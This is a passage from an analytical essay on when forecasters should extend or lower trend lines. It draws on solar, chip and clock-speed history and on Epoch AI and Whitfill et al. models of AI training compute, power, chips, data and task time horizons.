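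Forecasters without that defence also guessed too low. In 2019 the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly installations to top out at 120–125 GW through 2024, a level the industry had passed by 2020. Creutzig (2017), in *Why solar keeps being underestimated*, found that even Greenpeace's scenarios from 2007 to 2010 were too low. The IEA had predicted growth of 16–32% a year between 1998 and 2010, but actual growth averaged 38%. Over ten years, growth of 38% a year multiplies capacity by 25, compared with 5.7 at half that rate. Creutzig thinks the models missed a feedback in which subsidies and enthusiastic buyers sped up installation, which lowered costs and brought in more buyers.

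Øvrebø reports that the IEA now expects installations to fall 14% in 2026, the first drop in more than a decade. The main cause is that China now makes solar and wind producers sell on the open market at much lower prices. The research firm BloombergNEF also sees several large markets becoming saturated, with more hours in which solar plants must switch off to protect the grid. This resembles the loss of value that the IEA's analysts described after the 2018 outlook. They had identified a real limit, but installations grew more than sixfold before the slowdown.

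If the IEA's new forecast for 2030 is right, the 27% trend will be more than three times too high. It would still be proportionally closer to the outcome than the level line, as it will be for any outcome above about 460 GW, the geometric mean of the two. Some of the agency's critics may also have been too optimistic. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer, who reviewed every outlook from 1993 to 2022 and summarised the results in pv magazine, expected the market to reach 1,000 GW a year between 2025 and 2030.

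### The many predicted ends of Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip had doubled every year. He predicted that the doubling would continue until 1975, when a chip would hold about 65,000 components. Moore's law now usually means a doubling every two years, and engineers have predicted its end many times.

In the 1980s many in the chip industry expected optical printing, which uses light to draw circuits on silicon, to fail once features shrank to about a micrometre or slightly less. Light blurs patterns close in size to its wavelength. Chipmakers moved to shorter wavelengths, put water between the lens and the silicon, printed fine patterns in several passes, and in 2019 began mass production with extreme ultraviolet light.

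Paul Packan, an Intel engineer, warned in *Science* in 1999 that transistors were approaching basic physical limits with no known solutions. One problem was an insulating layer that would soon be only a few atoms thick and leak current. In 2007 Intel began selling chips with a different insulator, based on hafnium, which could be made thicker so that it leaked less. An outsider who lowered the trend line in 1999 because of this article would have been wrong about the next decade, even though Packan had described the problem accurately.

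The physicist Laszlo Kish argued in 2002 that thermal noise could abruptly break Moore's law within six to eight years. Intel's largest processor that year had about 220 million transistors, and its largest in 2010 had 2.3 billion. Kish's argument was partly about rising clock speeds, which did stall around 2005 because chips were getting too hot.

The two-year doubling in transistors per chip has held up well over the long run. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and Nvidia's H100 had 80 billion in 2022, or one doubling every 2.0 years. Some of the increase came from making chips bigger. The H100 has nearly 70 times the area of Intel's chip, and transistors per square millimetre doubled only every 2.7 years. Recent sceptics therefore have a better case than earlier ones. In 2015 Intel's chief executive said the company's doublings were taking closer to two and a half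 years.

Moore's law also includes a successful downward adjustment. In 1975 Moore changed the expected pace from a doubling every year to one every two years. Part of the earlier growth had come from using the space on each chip more cleverly. Moore knew how much this had contributed and judged that little space remained to save. Had the yearly doubling continued from 65,000 components in 1975, a chip in 2022 would have had about 9 × 10¹⁸, roughly a hundred million times as many as the H100. The trend line that later pessimists failed to beat already included Moore's adjustment.

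### Whether surviving trends mislead

Steep trends that continued despite sceptics' doubts are easy to find among technologies that are now everywhere. Solar panels and computer chips are famous because their growth lasted. In 2015, wind power also had a record year and falling costs behind it, but a forecaster who extended its growth to 2017 would have been wrong. If people mostly remember the trends that lasted, extrapolation will look safer to them than it is.

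A fair test needs technologies that researchers chose without regard to how well the trend held. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas on cost and production data for 62 technologies, using data up to earlier dates to forecast later costs. Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, gave the best forecasts. This answers much of the objection that trends are selected because they held, though technologies that failed early may not have left enough data to be included.

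*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tests trend lines against expert judgement for six energy technologies. The researchers made forecasts from the data available at various past dates, using either Wright's law or a steady yearly decline. They then compared these forecasts and experts' earlier cost estimates with actual costs in 2019.

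The formulas' 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The formulas' middle estimates were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account by CMCC, a research centre involved in the study. Both methods were too pessimistic, with middle estimates above the actual cost for five of the six. Because the formulas already predicted too little progress, cutting their predictions further to allow for limits would generally have made them less accurate.

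Six related technologies over at most ten years is a small sample, and the same climate policies pushed down the cost of several of them at once. Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that formulas usually beat experts. The experts were also estimating costs from scratch, whereas an AI forecaster who allows for a power shortage starts from a trend line and adjusts it.

Two other findings support leaving the trend line alone. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way and colleagues, 2022) reports that large energy models projected that solar costs would fall by an average of 2.6% a year in the 2010s, while the actual rate was about 15%. Over ten years, the first rate cuts costs by about a quarter and the second by four-fifths. Some of the models also set a minimum cost, and actual costs fell below it. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*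 describes a collection of 1,100 expert forecasts that indicated battery prices of about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Battery packs reached that price in 2024.

Nearly all this evidence concerns costs, which can keep falling for a very long time without using anything up. Training compute and power demand grow, and they cannot exceed larger totals such as the world's chip production or electricity supply. The cost studies therefore provide better support for extrapolating the price of computing than for extrapolating how much of it developers will use.

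### How people misjudge exponential growth

In the classic experiments on how people extrapolate exponential growth, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people the start of a rapidly growing series and asked them to continue it by intuition. If the true series is y = e^(bx), each step multiplies it by e^b. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) recall in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* that people's answers fitted a growth factor of αe^(βb), where α was about 1 and β was typically below 0.2. People did multiply at each step, but they typically used less than a fifth of the true exponent.

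In the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, each number is about 2.7 times the last, so five steps later it reaches about 22,000. Someone with a β of 0.2 would multiply by only 1.22 at each step and answer about 400, which is about 1.7 orders of magnitude too low. Wagenaar and Timmers found that showing people more of the series didn't help.

Later experiments confirm the error but show that it depends heavily on how the growth rate is described. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, participants estimated the spread of a disease over 30 days. Among those told that cases grew 26% a day, 90% guessed too low, and the median answer was 15,000, while the correct answer was 999,253. Among those told that cases doubled every three days, only 67% guessed too low, and the median was 256,000. When growth was slower and described by its doubling time, most people did not guess too low.

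The type of chart matters even more for AI. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* showed 122 people graphs of an epidemic. They severely underestimated its growth on ordinary scales, but some guesses on logarithmic scales were close to the truth. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people underestimated future growth on an ordinary scale and overestimated it on a logarithmic one. AI forecasters nearly always work with logarithmic charts and doubling times, so they probably underestimate growth less than the classic result suggests, and may even overestimate it.

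Intuition could still affect the decision to adjust. A forecaster may read the line correctly, see that it implies a 10 GW training run, and lower it because the number seems absurd. Social pressure could have the same effect. Gambhir told Quartz that "Experts risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in costs within ten years, though solar power costs fell by about that much in the 2010s. Some psychologists think flattening a trend is sensible, because many things that grow exponentially at first later level off.

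### How Epoch AI applies the view

*AI in 2030* is the most detailed application of this view to AI. After checking what caused recent growth, Epoch AI accepts three kinds of reason for expecting that growth to change: investors might lose confidence or governments might regulate tightly; chips or energy might run short; or AI might automate much of its own research, which would speed growth up. Epoch AI examined each input and found no single compelling reason to expect a slowdown before 2030, so it forecast that the largest models that year would use about 1,000 times the training compute of those in 2025.

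Epoch AI thought that training runs could use up the public stock of human-written text before 2030, and possibly before 2027. It didn't lower its compute forecast, because it expected other kinds of data to fill the gap. It was more cautious about power. The trend implied that the largest training run would need about 10 GW by 2030, and Epoch AI acknowledged that more than a few gigawatts might be impossible to arrange in time. But developers could spread a run over several sites or build their own solar and gas plants, so it kept the trend as its forecast and treated "multiple gigawatts" as the minimum to expect.

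A forecaster who leaves the trend line alone still has to choose which trend to extend. Epoch AI reported that the power used by frontier training runs had grown 2.1-fold a year and their total energy use about threefold, which implies that runs were getting about 1.4 times longer each year. It also thought run lengths might stop growing, citing reports that they had settled at around two months. If run lengths stopped growing and nothing else sped up, training compute would grow 2.8- to 3.5-fold a year instead of four- to fivefold, which would lower a five-year forecast by a factor of about six. Epoch AI kept the forecast for total compute, which assumes that developers will make up the difference with more or better chips.

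The most serious objection is that spending cannot grow faster than the economy forever. By Epoch AI's figures, the hardware for a leading training run in 2030 would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of US GDP. The cost of such hardware had been growing 1.9-fold a year. If that continued, a single cluster would cost a tenth of today's US GDP by about 2034 and all of it before 2040.

Epoch AI replies that AI companies' revenue has been growing two- to threefold a year and would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Developers could then pay for each larger cluster with income from earlier models, and investors would see evidence of demand before investing more. If AI raised productivity across the economy, it could be worth trillions of dollars, enough to justify the spending.

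That answers the objection for forecasts to 2030, provided revenue keeps growing. Revenue growth can't support the trend for much longer, because the size of the economy limits revenue too. If AI revenue reached $300 billion in 2030 and kept tripling every year, it would exceed today's US economy by 2035, before the cost of a cluster did.

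## The case for lowering the trend line where a measured limit crosses it

A forecaster can accept most of the case for extrapolation and still sometimes lower a trend line. Many forecasters who wrongly predicted slowdowns in solar power and computer chips had found a real obstacle, but they hadn't established when it would slow growth or how long engineers would need to get around it. On this view, a forecaster lowers the line only if the limit can be measured in the same units as the trend, the trend crosses the limit before the forecast date, and relief, such as a new factory or a different design, would take longer to arrive than the time left.

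If a trend is G orders of magnitude below its limit and gains g orders of magnitude a year while the limit gains h, they meet in G ÷ (g − h) years. The forecast follows the trend line until then and the limit afterwards. A trend that starts one order of magnitude below a fixed limit and gains 0.6 a year reaches it in 1.7 years. If the limit gains 0.4 a year, the trend takes five years to reach it. Because the crossing date depends on the difference between the growth rates, a small error in either can move it by years.

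### Processor clock speeds

The best historical case for this kind of adjustment is the clock speed of computer processors, the number of cycles a chip completes each second. *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (Gelsinger, 2001) reports that the clock speed of Intel's leading processors almost doubled every two years during the 1990s. Growth stopped in the mid-2000s because the chips were getting too hot.

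The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) traces the problem to the breakdown of a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues published in 1974. Suppose engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and voltage by a factor of κ, typically 1.4. Then κ² times as many transistors fit in the same area, each can switch κ times as often, and each switch uses 1/κ³ of the energy. Power per unit of area is the product of the three:

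κ² × κ × 1/κ³ = 1

Chips that followed the rule could get faster without getting hotter. But designers raised clock speeds more than the rule allowed and lowered voltages less. According to ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001), a chapter of the chip industry's shared roadmap, speed doubled each generation instead of rising 1.4-fold, and voltage fell to 0.85 times its previous level instead of 0.7. The energy of a switch depends on the square of the voltage, so these figures imply that power per unit area roughly doubled each generation. Air cooling can remove only about 130 watts from a chip.

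The industry knew about the problem. Gelsinger, then Intel's architecture chief, extended the trends to 2008 and called the resulting power use "prohibitively large". The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001) reported his warning that chips of the existing design would be as hot as nuclear reactors by the end of the decade. Yet he ended his paper by predicting processors of 20 to 30 GHz for 2010. The 2001 roadmap also projected that processors built with existing techniques would use more than 20 times the power limit by the end of its 15-year span, but it still showed clock speeds rising to 28.8 GHz in 2016.

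The table compares the roadmap's figures, from *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002), with a doubling every two years from the same 2001 starting point of 1.7 GHz. Naffziger (2006) showed in an engineering talk that speeds had levelled off below 4 GHz, so all errors are measured against 4 GHz, in orders of magnitude. Using IBM's unusually fast 4.7 GHz Power6 chip instead would reduce each error by 0.07.

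| Year | Doubling every two years | 2001 roadmap | Error of trend | Error of roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 6.7 GHz | 5.2 GHz | +0.23 | +0.11 |
| 2007 | 13.5 GHz | 6.7 GHz | +0.53 | +0.23 |
| 2010 | 38.1 GHz | 11.5 GHz | +0.98 | +0.46 |

The roadmap did lower the trend line. McNees's ratio, J, was about 0.5 for 2010, so the cut was in the right direction and about half as large as it should have been. But the cut had little to do with heat. Half of the past growth in speed had come from doing less work in each cycle, and designers were running out of work to remove. The clock-speed model included the power limit only from 2007, according to ITRS's *System Drivers* (2009), and speeds had already stalled by then. The revised model started at 4.7 GHz and let speeds rise at most 1.25-fold per generation, which was still somewhat too high.

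The roadmap's numbers were partly targets. Kahng, who chaired its design group, listed "requirement" versus "prediction" among the tensions in writing it. Intel also had reason to distrust cautious forecasts. In 1989 it predicted that a processor in 2000 would run at over 250 MHz, which Gelsinger acknowledged was much too low. The roadmap's 1999 edition forecast 4.15 GHz for 2005, according to a report on Design & Reuse, a chip-industry website. That was almost exactly right, but the 2001 edition raised the forecast by a quarter.

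Chips had also run into a heat problem in the early 1980s. Designers relieved it by moving to CMOS, a type of circuit that uses power mainly when it switches, which cut the power needed for a computation by a factor of more than 30. For the leaky insulating layer that Packan warned about in 1999, Kahng's slides listed a new type of insulator as a potential solution in fast processors from about 2007, the year Intel began selling chips that used it. For heat, the slides projected that designers would need a 25-fold improvement in power management by 2016, and no single technology was expected to deliver it. A forecaster in 2002 could have distinguished the leakage problem from the heat problem by asking how soon each would be relieved.

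Heat limited clock speeds, but the number of transistors on a chip kept growing. Designers began putting several slower processors on each chip, as Gelsinger had proposed in 2001. The National Research Council reports that performance on a single stream of work improved by more than 50% a year until about 2004 and much more slowly afterwards. A forecaster would have been right to lower the trend line for clock speeds because of heat, but not the one for transistor counts.

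### Converting power, chips and data into FLOP

Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling to 2030 is a detailed attempt to measure AI's limits in the units of the trend. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and six years of fourfold growth gives 2 × 10²⁹. For power and chips, the conversion to training compute relies on a simple product:

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each × fraction of that speed achieved × training time

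An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. Sixteen million H100s running at 40% of that speed for six months would perform 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

To estimate how much power such a run would need, Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip needed 1,700 watts, for a total of 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

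US data centres had about 40 GW of capacity, which would reach about 90 GW by 2030 at 15% growth a year. Other uses would take about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. Epoch AI assumed that the best-supplied company would get a third of that 30 GW and could devote 80% of its share to one run. That gives 8 GW, slightly more than the run needs.

The power left for AI is the difference between two large numbers, so it is sensitive to the growth rate of total capacity. If capacity grew 10% a year instead of 15%, about 12 GW would remain for AI. The largest run could have about 3 GW of that, half of what the trend requires. At 20% growth, it could have about 16 GW. Allowing for such uncertainties, Epoch AI estimated that a run spread over several sites would have 2 to 45 GW available, enough for 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. A single campus of 1 to 5 GW would support 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

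Chip production was limited most by advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and by the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Silicon wafers were less of a constraint, since two million H100s would use only about 5% of the yearly capacity of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the company that makes Nvidia's chips. TSMC planned to expand packaging by 60% a year through 2026. Epoch AI assumed that production of AI chips would grow 30–100% a year, then subtracted the chips that other companies would own and those that would be used to serve users. Its median estimate was that 100 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 20 million to 400 million, would be available for one training run. The median would be enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

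The ceiling from data depends on a rule of thumb, known as Chinchilla scaling, that a model should train on about 20 tokens for each of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. With D tokens, the model should therefore have D/20 parameters, and the run uses:

6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3D² FLOP

The web held roughly 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, enough for a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is less than half of what the trend implies for 2030. If text were the only usable data, that would be a reason to lower the line. Epoch AI thought that images, video and audio might triple the usable data, which would raise the ceiling about ninefold because the ceiling grows with the square of the amount of data. Squaring also magnifies uncertainty. Estimates of usable data ranged from 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens,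 a factor of 50, but the resulting ceilings differed by a factor of more than 3,000.

The last limit is the time that even a very large cluster needs for steps it must do in order. A model processes each batch of data layer by layer, forward and then backward, and the chips must exchange results within each layer. The shortest possible run is therefore:

Time per layer × number of layers × number of batches

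Larger models have more layers and, under the 20-token rule, train on more data, so above some amount of training compute, a run can't finish within nine months however many chips the developer buys. Epoch AI put this limit at 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP.

The table gives Epoch AI's 80% ranges. Each midpoint is the geometric mean of its range's endpoints, and the last column compares the midpoint with the trend's 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, in orders of magnitude.

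| Limit | Largest run allowed in 2030 | Midpoint | Midpoint compared with trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 0 |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 7 × 10²⁹ | +0.5 |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3 × 10³⁰ | +1.2 |
| Steps in sequence | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 2 × 10³¹ | +1.9 |

None of the midpoints is below the trend, so the study kept the trend of fourfold yearly growth. The midpoint for power only matched the trend, however. If the range for power is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, there was about an even chance that the true ceiling would be too low for the trend. On the other hand, Epoch AI made cautious assumptions. It left out AI-generated training data and assumed that power supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts expected.

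### Several uncertain ceilings at once

A training run needs power, chips and data together, so the lowest of the three limits determines how large it can be. When the limits are uncertain, the lowest tends to be lower than any one of them considered alone, just as the lowest of three dice is usually lower than a single roll.

Suppose four independent ceilings on training compute have the same median, and each is normally distributed on a log scale with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. The lowest ceiling sets the limit, and its median is the level that all four have a 50% chance of exceeding. Because the ceilings are independent, each must have a 0.5^(1/4) chance, or 84%, of exceeding that level, which is therefore about one standard deviation below the median they share. The median limit on training compute is then about one fifth of what it would be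 with only one ceiling.

If the median estimate for each of the four limits is level with the trend, and the limits are independent, the chance that all four would permit the trend is only one in 16. A forecaster who checked each limit separately might miss this and leave the trend line unchanged.

This calculation exaggerates the effect if the limits tend to ease or tighten together. An investment boom, for example, would fund both power plants and chip factories. The table shows the results of repeating the calculation with every pair of limits equally correlated.

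| Correlation between limits | Joint median, orders of magnitude below each limit's median | Training compute compared with one limit alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 48% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

Epoch AI's model assumed a correlation of 0.5 between growth in data-centre power and growth in chip production, and 0.7 between the stocks of text, images and video. At least one of its assumptions looks doubtful. It assumed a correlation of +0.5 between longer training runs and faster growth in power, but the reason given is that developers would train for longer if power were scarce, which implies a negative correlation.

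The joint effect is smaller for Epoch AI's estimates than in the example because the four medians differ, and the limit from sequential steps is so far above the trend that it hardly matters. A rough calculation that treats the four ranges as independent and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale gives a joint median of about 10²⁹ FLOP, half of what the trend implies, and about a one-in-three chance that all four limits allow the trend to continue. Positive correlation would move the joint median back towards the midpoint of the power range, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. At fourfold yearly growth, halving the forecast is equivalent to a six-month delay, so even the full method justified little or no adjustment for 2030.

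### The leading companies' share of world computing

In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You works out how long the leading companies can keep taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. He estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's data-centre capacity rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW the year after that. Including improvements in chips, its computing power grew about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

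Suppose the two companies start with 20% of the world total and keep growing fourfold a year while that total grows threefold. Their share then rises by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching roughly 80% within five. Soon afterwards their growth must slow to match the world's, unless world production speeds up.

Nobody can use more than 100% of the world's computing, so the limit is certain, but when the companies would reach it is uncertain. At the assumed rates, they would reach it after 5.6 years. If their computing grew 3.5-fold a year, it would take more than ten years. If their computing grew fourfold a year and the world's only 2.5-fold, it would take less than three and a half. In You's view, the calculation is a "naïve illustration" and there is too little data to establish a stable trend in either growth rate.

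World production could speed up, but at great expense. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading companies have used up their room to expand, continued fourfold growth would require this spending to more than double every year, even though chips keep providing more computing per dollar. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030. Josh You thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

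The right adjustment for this limit is a gentler slope. If growth fell from fourfold to threefold a year, the forecast would be 2.4 times lower after three years, or 0.37 orders of magnitude. Even flat spending would keep adding to the stock of chips, so You sees no reason to expect progress to hit a "wall" in 2029. The companies' largest training runs also use only part of their total compute, so they could keep the training trend going for a while by moving chips from other work.

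### How long a training run can last

Longer training runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. In its data on 38 frontier language models, run lengths have grown about 1.4-fold a year.

This can't continue for long, because a developer who starts training commits to the chips and methods of that day. A competitor who starts later can use better ones. Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result threefold a year, and that the computing a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold. Together these improve results about fourfold a year. For a run of L years that must finish on a fixed date, the value of the computing is therefore proportional to:

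L × 4.05^(−L)

A longer training run adds computing time but has to start with older technology. These two effects balance at a run length of L = 1/ln 4.05, or 0.71 years, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of 8.6 months. Because the rates are uncertain, the best length could be anywhere from 6 to 14 months. If training time keeps growing on trend, frontier runs would reach the best length in May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029.

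The limit is soft. By the same formula, a 12-month run is only about 6% less valuable than one of the best length, so a developer short of chips might accept the loss. Developers could also make up for the missing growth by using more chips in each run, which is why Epoch AI says only that compute growth "could" slow after 2027.

A limit on training time also tightens the power limit, because doing the same training in less time takes more chips, and more chips need more power. The 6 GW estimate for 2030 assumed that runs would become three times as long as Llama's 72 days, or about seven months, which is still within the training-time limit. If runs stayed near their 2024 length, the same training compute would need about 17 GW, roughly twice the 8 GW that Epoch AI expected the best-supplied company to have. A forecaster who keeps the compute trend but expects run lengths to level off should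 check whether there is enough power for the larger cluster.

### Ceilings that are not forecasts, and ceilings that move

A ceiling shows how much supply would allow, and the outcome can be well below it. Epoch AI's 2024 study left open whether companies would pay for a training run of the size it found feasible. If the trend fits under every ceiling, that removes one reason to lower the forecast but doesn't show that the trend will continue. Money is also harder to treat as a measured limit, because a spending ceiling, like those in some forecasts from 2018 and 2022, depends on a guess about what investors will accept.

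The more serious objection is that ceilings move, often because the trend is approaching them. In 2022 the utility Georgia Power said it would need 17 times more electricity than it had forecast 18 months earlier, largely because of new data centres and factories. A ceiling based on the earlier forecast would have reflected how much demand the utility expected, not how much supply it could build. Epoch AI's chip ceiling would rise about tenfold if TSMC devoted all its most advanced production to AI. Its data ceiling might disappear if developers could use AI-generated text, though this would roughly double the compute needed for each model.

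Supporters of adjustment can answer that they count only limits that can't be eased in time. Their forecasts then depend on lead times, which are easier to check than future inventions but can still mislead. For example, the average wait for a US grid connection was five years, but the queue behind that figure held 1,480 GW of projects, more than the country's existing capacity. Developers withdraw most such projects, so the average may be a poor guide to how long a determined company would need.

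Lead times also determine which forecasts to lower. Epoch AI thought suppliers could expand power greatly if they planned three to five years ahead. In August 2024 there was still time to do that before 2030, so a power shortage was a weak reason to lower the 2030 figure. The same shortage is a much stronger reason to lower a forecast made in late 2026 about 2028. By contrast, the limit on the leading companies' share hardly affects a forecast for 2028, but by the mid-2030s fourfold growth would need a vast expansion of world chip production.

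## The case for building the limit into a model

Lead times can help a forecaster judge when a power shortage will slow the growth of compute, but not how much the shortage will hold back AI's abilities. Forecasters can convert gigawatts and chips into FLOP by multiplication, but they can't convert FLOP into a time horizon this way, because the time horizon also depends on algorithms, and a shortage of compute may slow improvements to those too. Anyone who lowers a capability trend line because of a power shortage is therefore assuming some degree of pass-through (the extent to which slower growth in an input slows growth in capability), often without stating the figure.

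The third view of trend lines is that forecasters should build the limit into an explicit model. They write down how inputs such as compute and research staff produce the outcome, apply the limit to those inputs, and calculate the effect, rather than moving the line by hand. If they are right about compute but wrong about how much it affects the outcome, other people can find the mistake. That is hard when a forecaster combines several reasons into one adjustment, as the British companies' planners did.

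### From compute to time horizons

The clearest example is the model behind the dates of 2029 and 2033 for month-long tasks. Whitfill and colleagues start from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a better algorithm gets the same result from half the operations, effective compute doubles. Let C be training compute, A algorithmic efficiency and Y the 50% time horizon. The first equation says only that the time horizon depends smoothly on effective compute:

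Y = F(A × C)

Write g for a growth rate, measured as the yearly change in a quantity's logarithm. Multiplying two quantities adds their growth rates, so:

g(Y) = γ × [g(C) + g(A)]

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%.

The second equation describes how algorithms improve. Developers test ideas in experiments, which use an amount of compute E. Whitfill and colleagues borrow a standard equation from the economics of research:

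dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The parameter λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that algorithmic efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If E grows steadily, this rate settles at the point where A^β grows as fast as E^λ:

g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E)

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that growth gets halfway to its settled rate in a matter of months.

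The last step is to assume that training and experiments each take a fixed share of a developer's research compute, R. Both then grow at the same rate as R, and:

g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g(R)

If γ and λ/β are constant, growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant because compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which is possible in their model only if γ is constant.

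They put γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β, which gives a multiplier of about 0.9. The time horizon should therefore grow almost as fast as compute, and at OpenAI the two did grow at nearly the same rate. The estimates also imply that about half of compute's effect comes directly from larger training runs and half from experiments that improve algorithms.

### What happens when compute growth halves

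Suppose a developer expands its compute tenfold every two years, or 3.2-fold a year, and the time horizon doubles every seven months. This pace might not last, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Investors are likely to expand in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check the returns before they pay for the next one. Each step takes longer as projects grow. If a tenfold step took four years instead of two, compute would grow 1.8-fold a year. That would halve its growth rate on a logarithmic scale, so the time horizon would double every 14 months.

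The table starts from a two-hour time horizon and begins the slowdown after two years.

| Time horizon | Doublings needed | Arrival without slowdown | Arrival with slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | 4.3 | 2.5 years | 3.0 years | 0.5 years |
| One working month (160 hours) | 6.3 | 3.7 years | 5.4 years | 1.7 years |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 10.0 | 5.8 years | 9.6 years | 3.8 years |

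Halving the growth rate doubles the time left to reach each milestone when the slowdown begins, so distant milestones are delayed much more than near ones. Someone who lowers a trend line by hand could easily miss this and delay every milestone by the same amount.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, models that use the same algorithms but differ in training compute should fall on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each with models of several sizes. They inferred Qwen's time horizons from its scores on other benchmarks. For Llama, they ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

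They then fitted a single slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The common slope accounted for 90.6% of the remaining variation (the "shared-slope R²"). The trend flattened somewhat for the largest models.

The flattening may have occurred because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest model with far less data per parameter. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues calculated the least compute that could have produced each model with an ideal balance of data and parameters. With these figures, the shared-slope R² rose to 0.949. With γ at 0.454, ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long if algorithms don't change.

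### OpenAI's spending plan as the limit

Whitfill and colleagues projected OpenAI's compute from the company's own forecast of its spending to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. After 2030, they assumed compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. They also assumed that the amount of computing a dollar buys would keep growing as it had since 2018, so any slowdown in compute comes from slower growth in spending. In this projection, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and much more slowly afterwards.

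This accounts for the four-year delay, from 2029 to 2033, in reaching a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability. If growth had only halved in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 would have slipped by at most two years, so the plan implies a sharper slowdown. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. AI agents reach any given horizon later at this higher reliability, so more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period.

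A company's spending plan is a weak measure of a limit. This one reflects what OpenAI expected, in 2025, to need and be able to pay for, and the company can revise it whenever revenue or investors' confidence changes. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario "primarily illustrative" and published a web tool that converts other compute paths into time horizons. The tool makes the plan easy to replace, but the 2033 date still depends on that plan.

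### Objections to proportional pass-through

Two quantities that both grow exponentially will look proportional whether or not one causes the other. Research staff and spending also grew quickly between 2019 and 2025, and a model built on either could fit the same trend. The Llama and Qwen test helps because it varies compute while holding algorithms fixed. But because algorithms are fixed, it can't show whether experiments drive algorithmic progress, which accounts for about half of the effect in the formula. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that other models with a constant γ would pass the test equally well, and they don't consider evidence from only two model families decisive.

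They also used their estimate of γ to calculate how fast algorithms have improved. The result, about 3.5-fold a year, closely matches an earlier estimate by other researchers, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold, so the match is weak support.

The flattening at the top of the line may mean that γ falls as compute grows. Whitfill and colleagues reply that this would make a slowdown in compute more damaging, because each further gain in the time horizon would need more compute than the last. When they let γ decline at the rate the data suggest, the delay to a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven, so they treat their main delays as a lower bound if returns are diminishing. The forecast is also sensitive to the shape of the line, since a slight bend in a line through 30 points added five years.

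The most important omission is AI that speeds up its own development. The main model treats compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, so it rules out by assumption a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues say the model holds only while compute is the main bottleneck, or until such a singularity begins.

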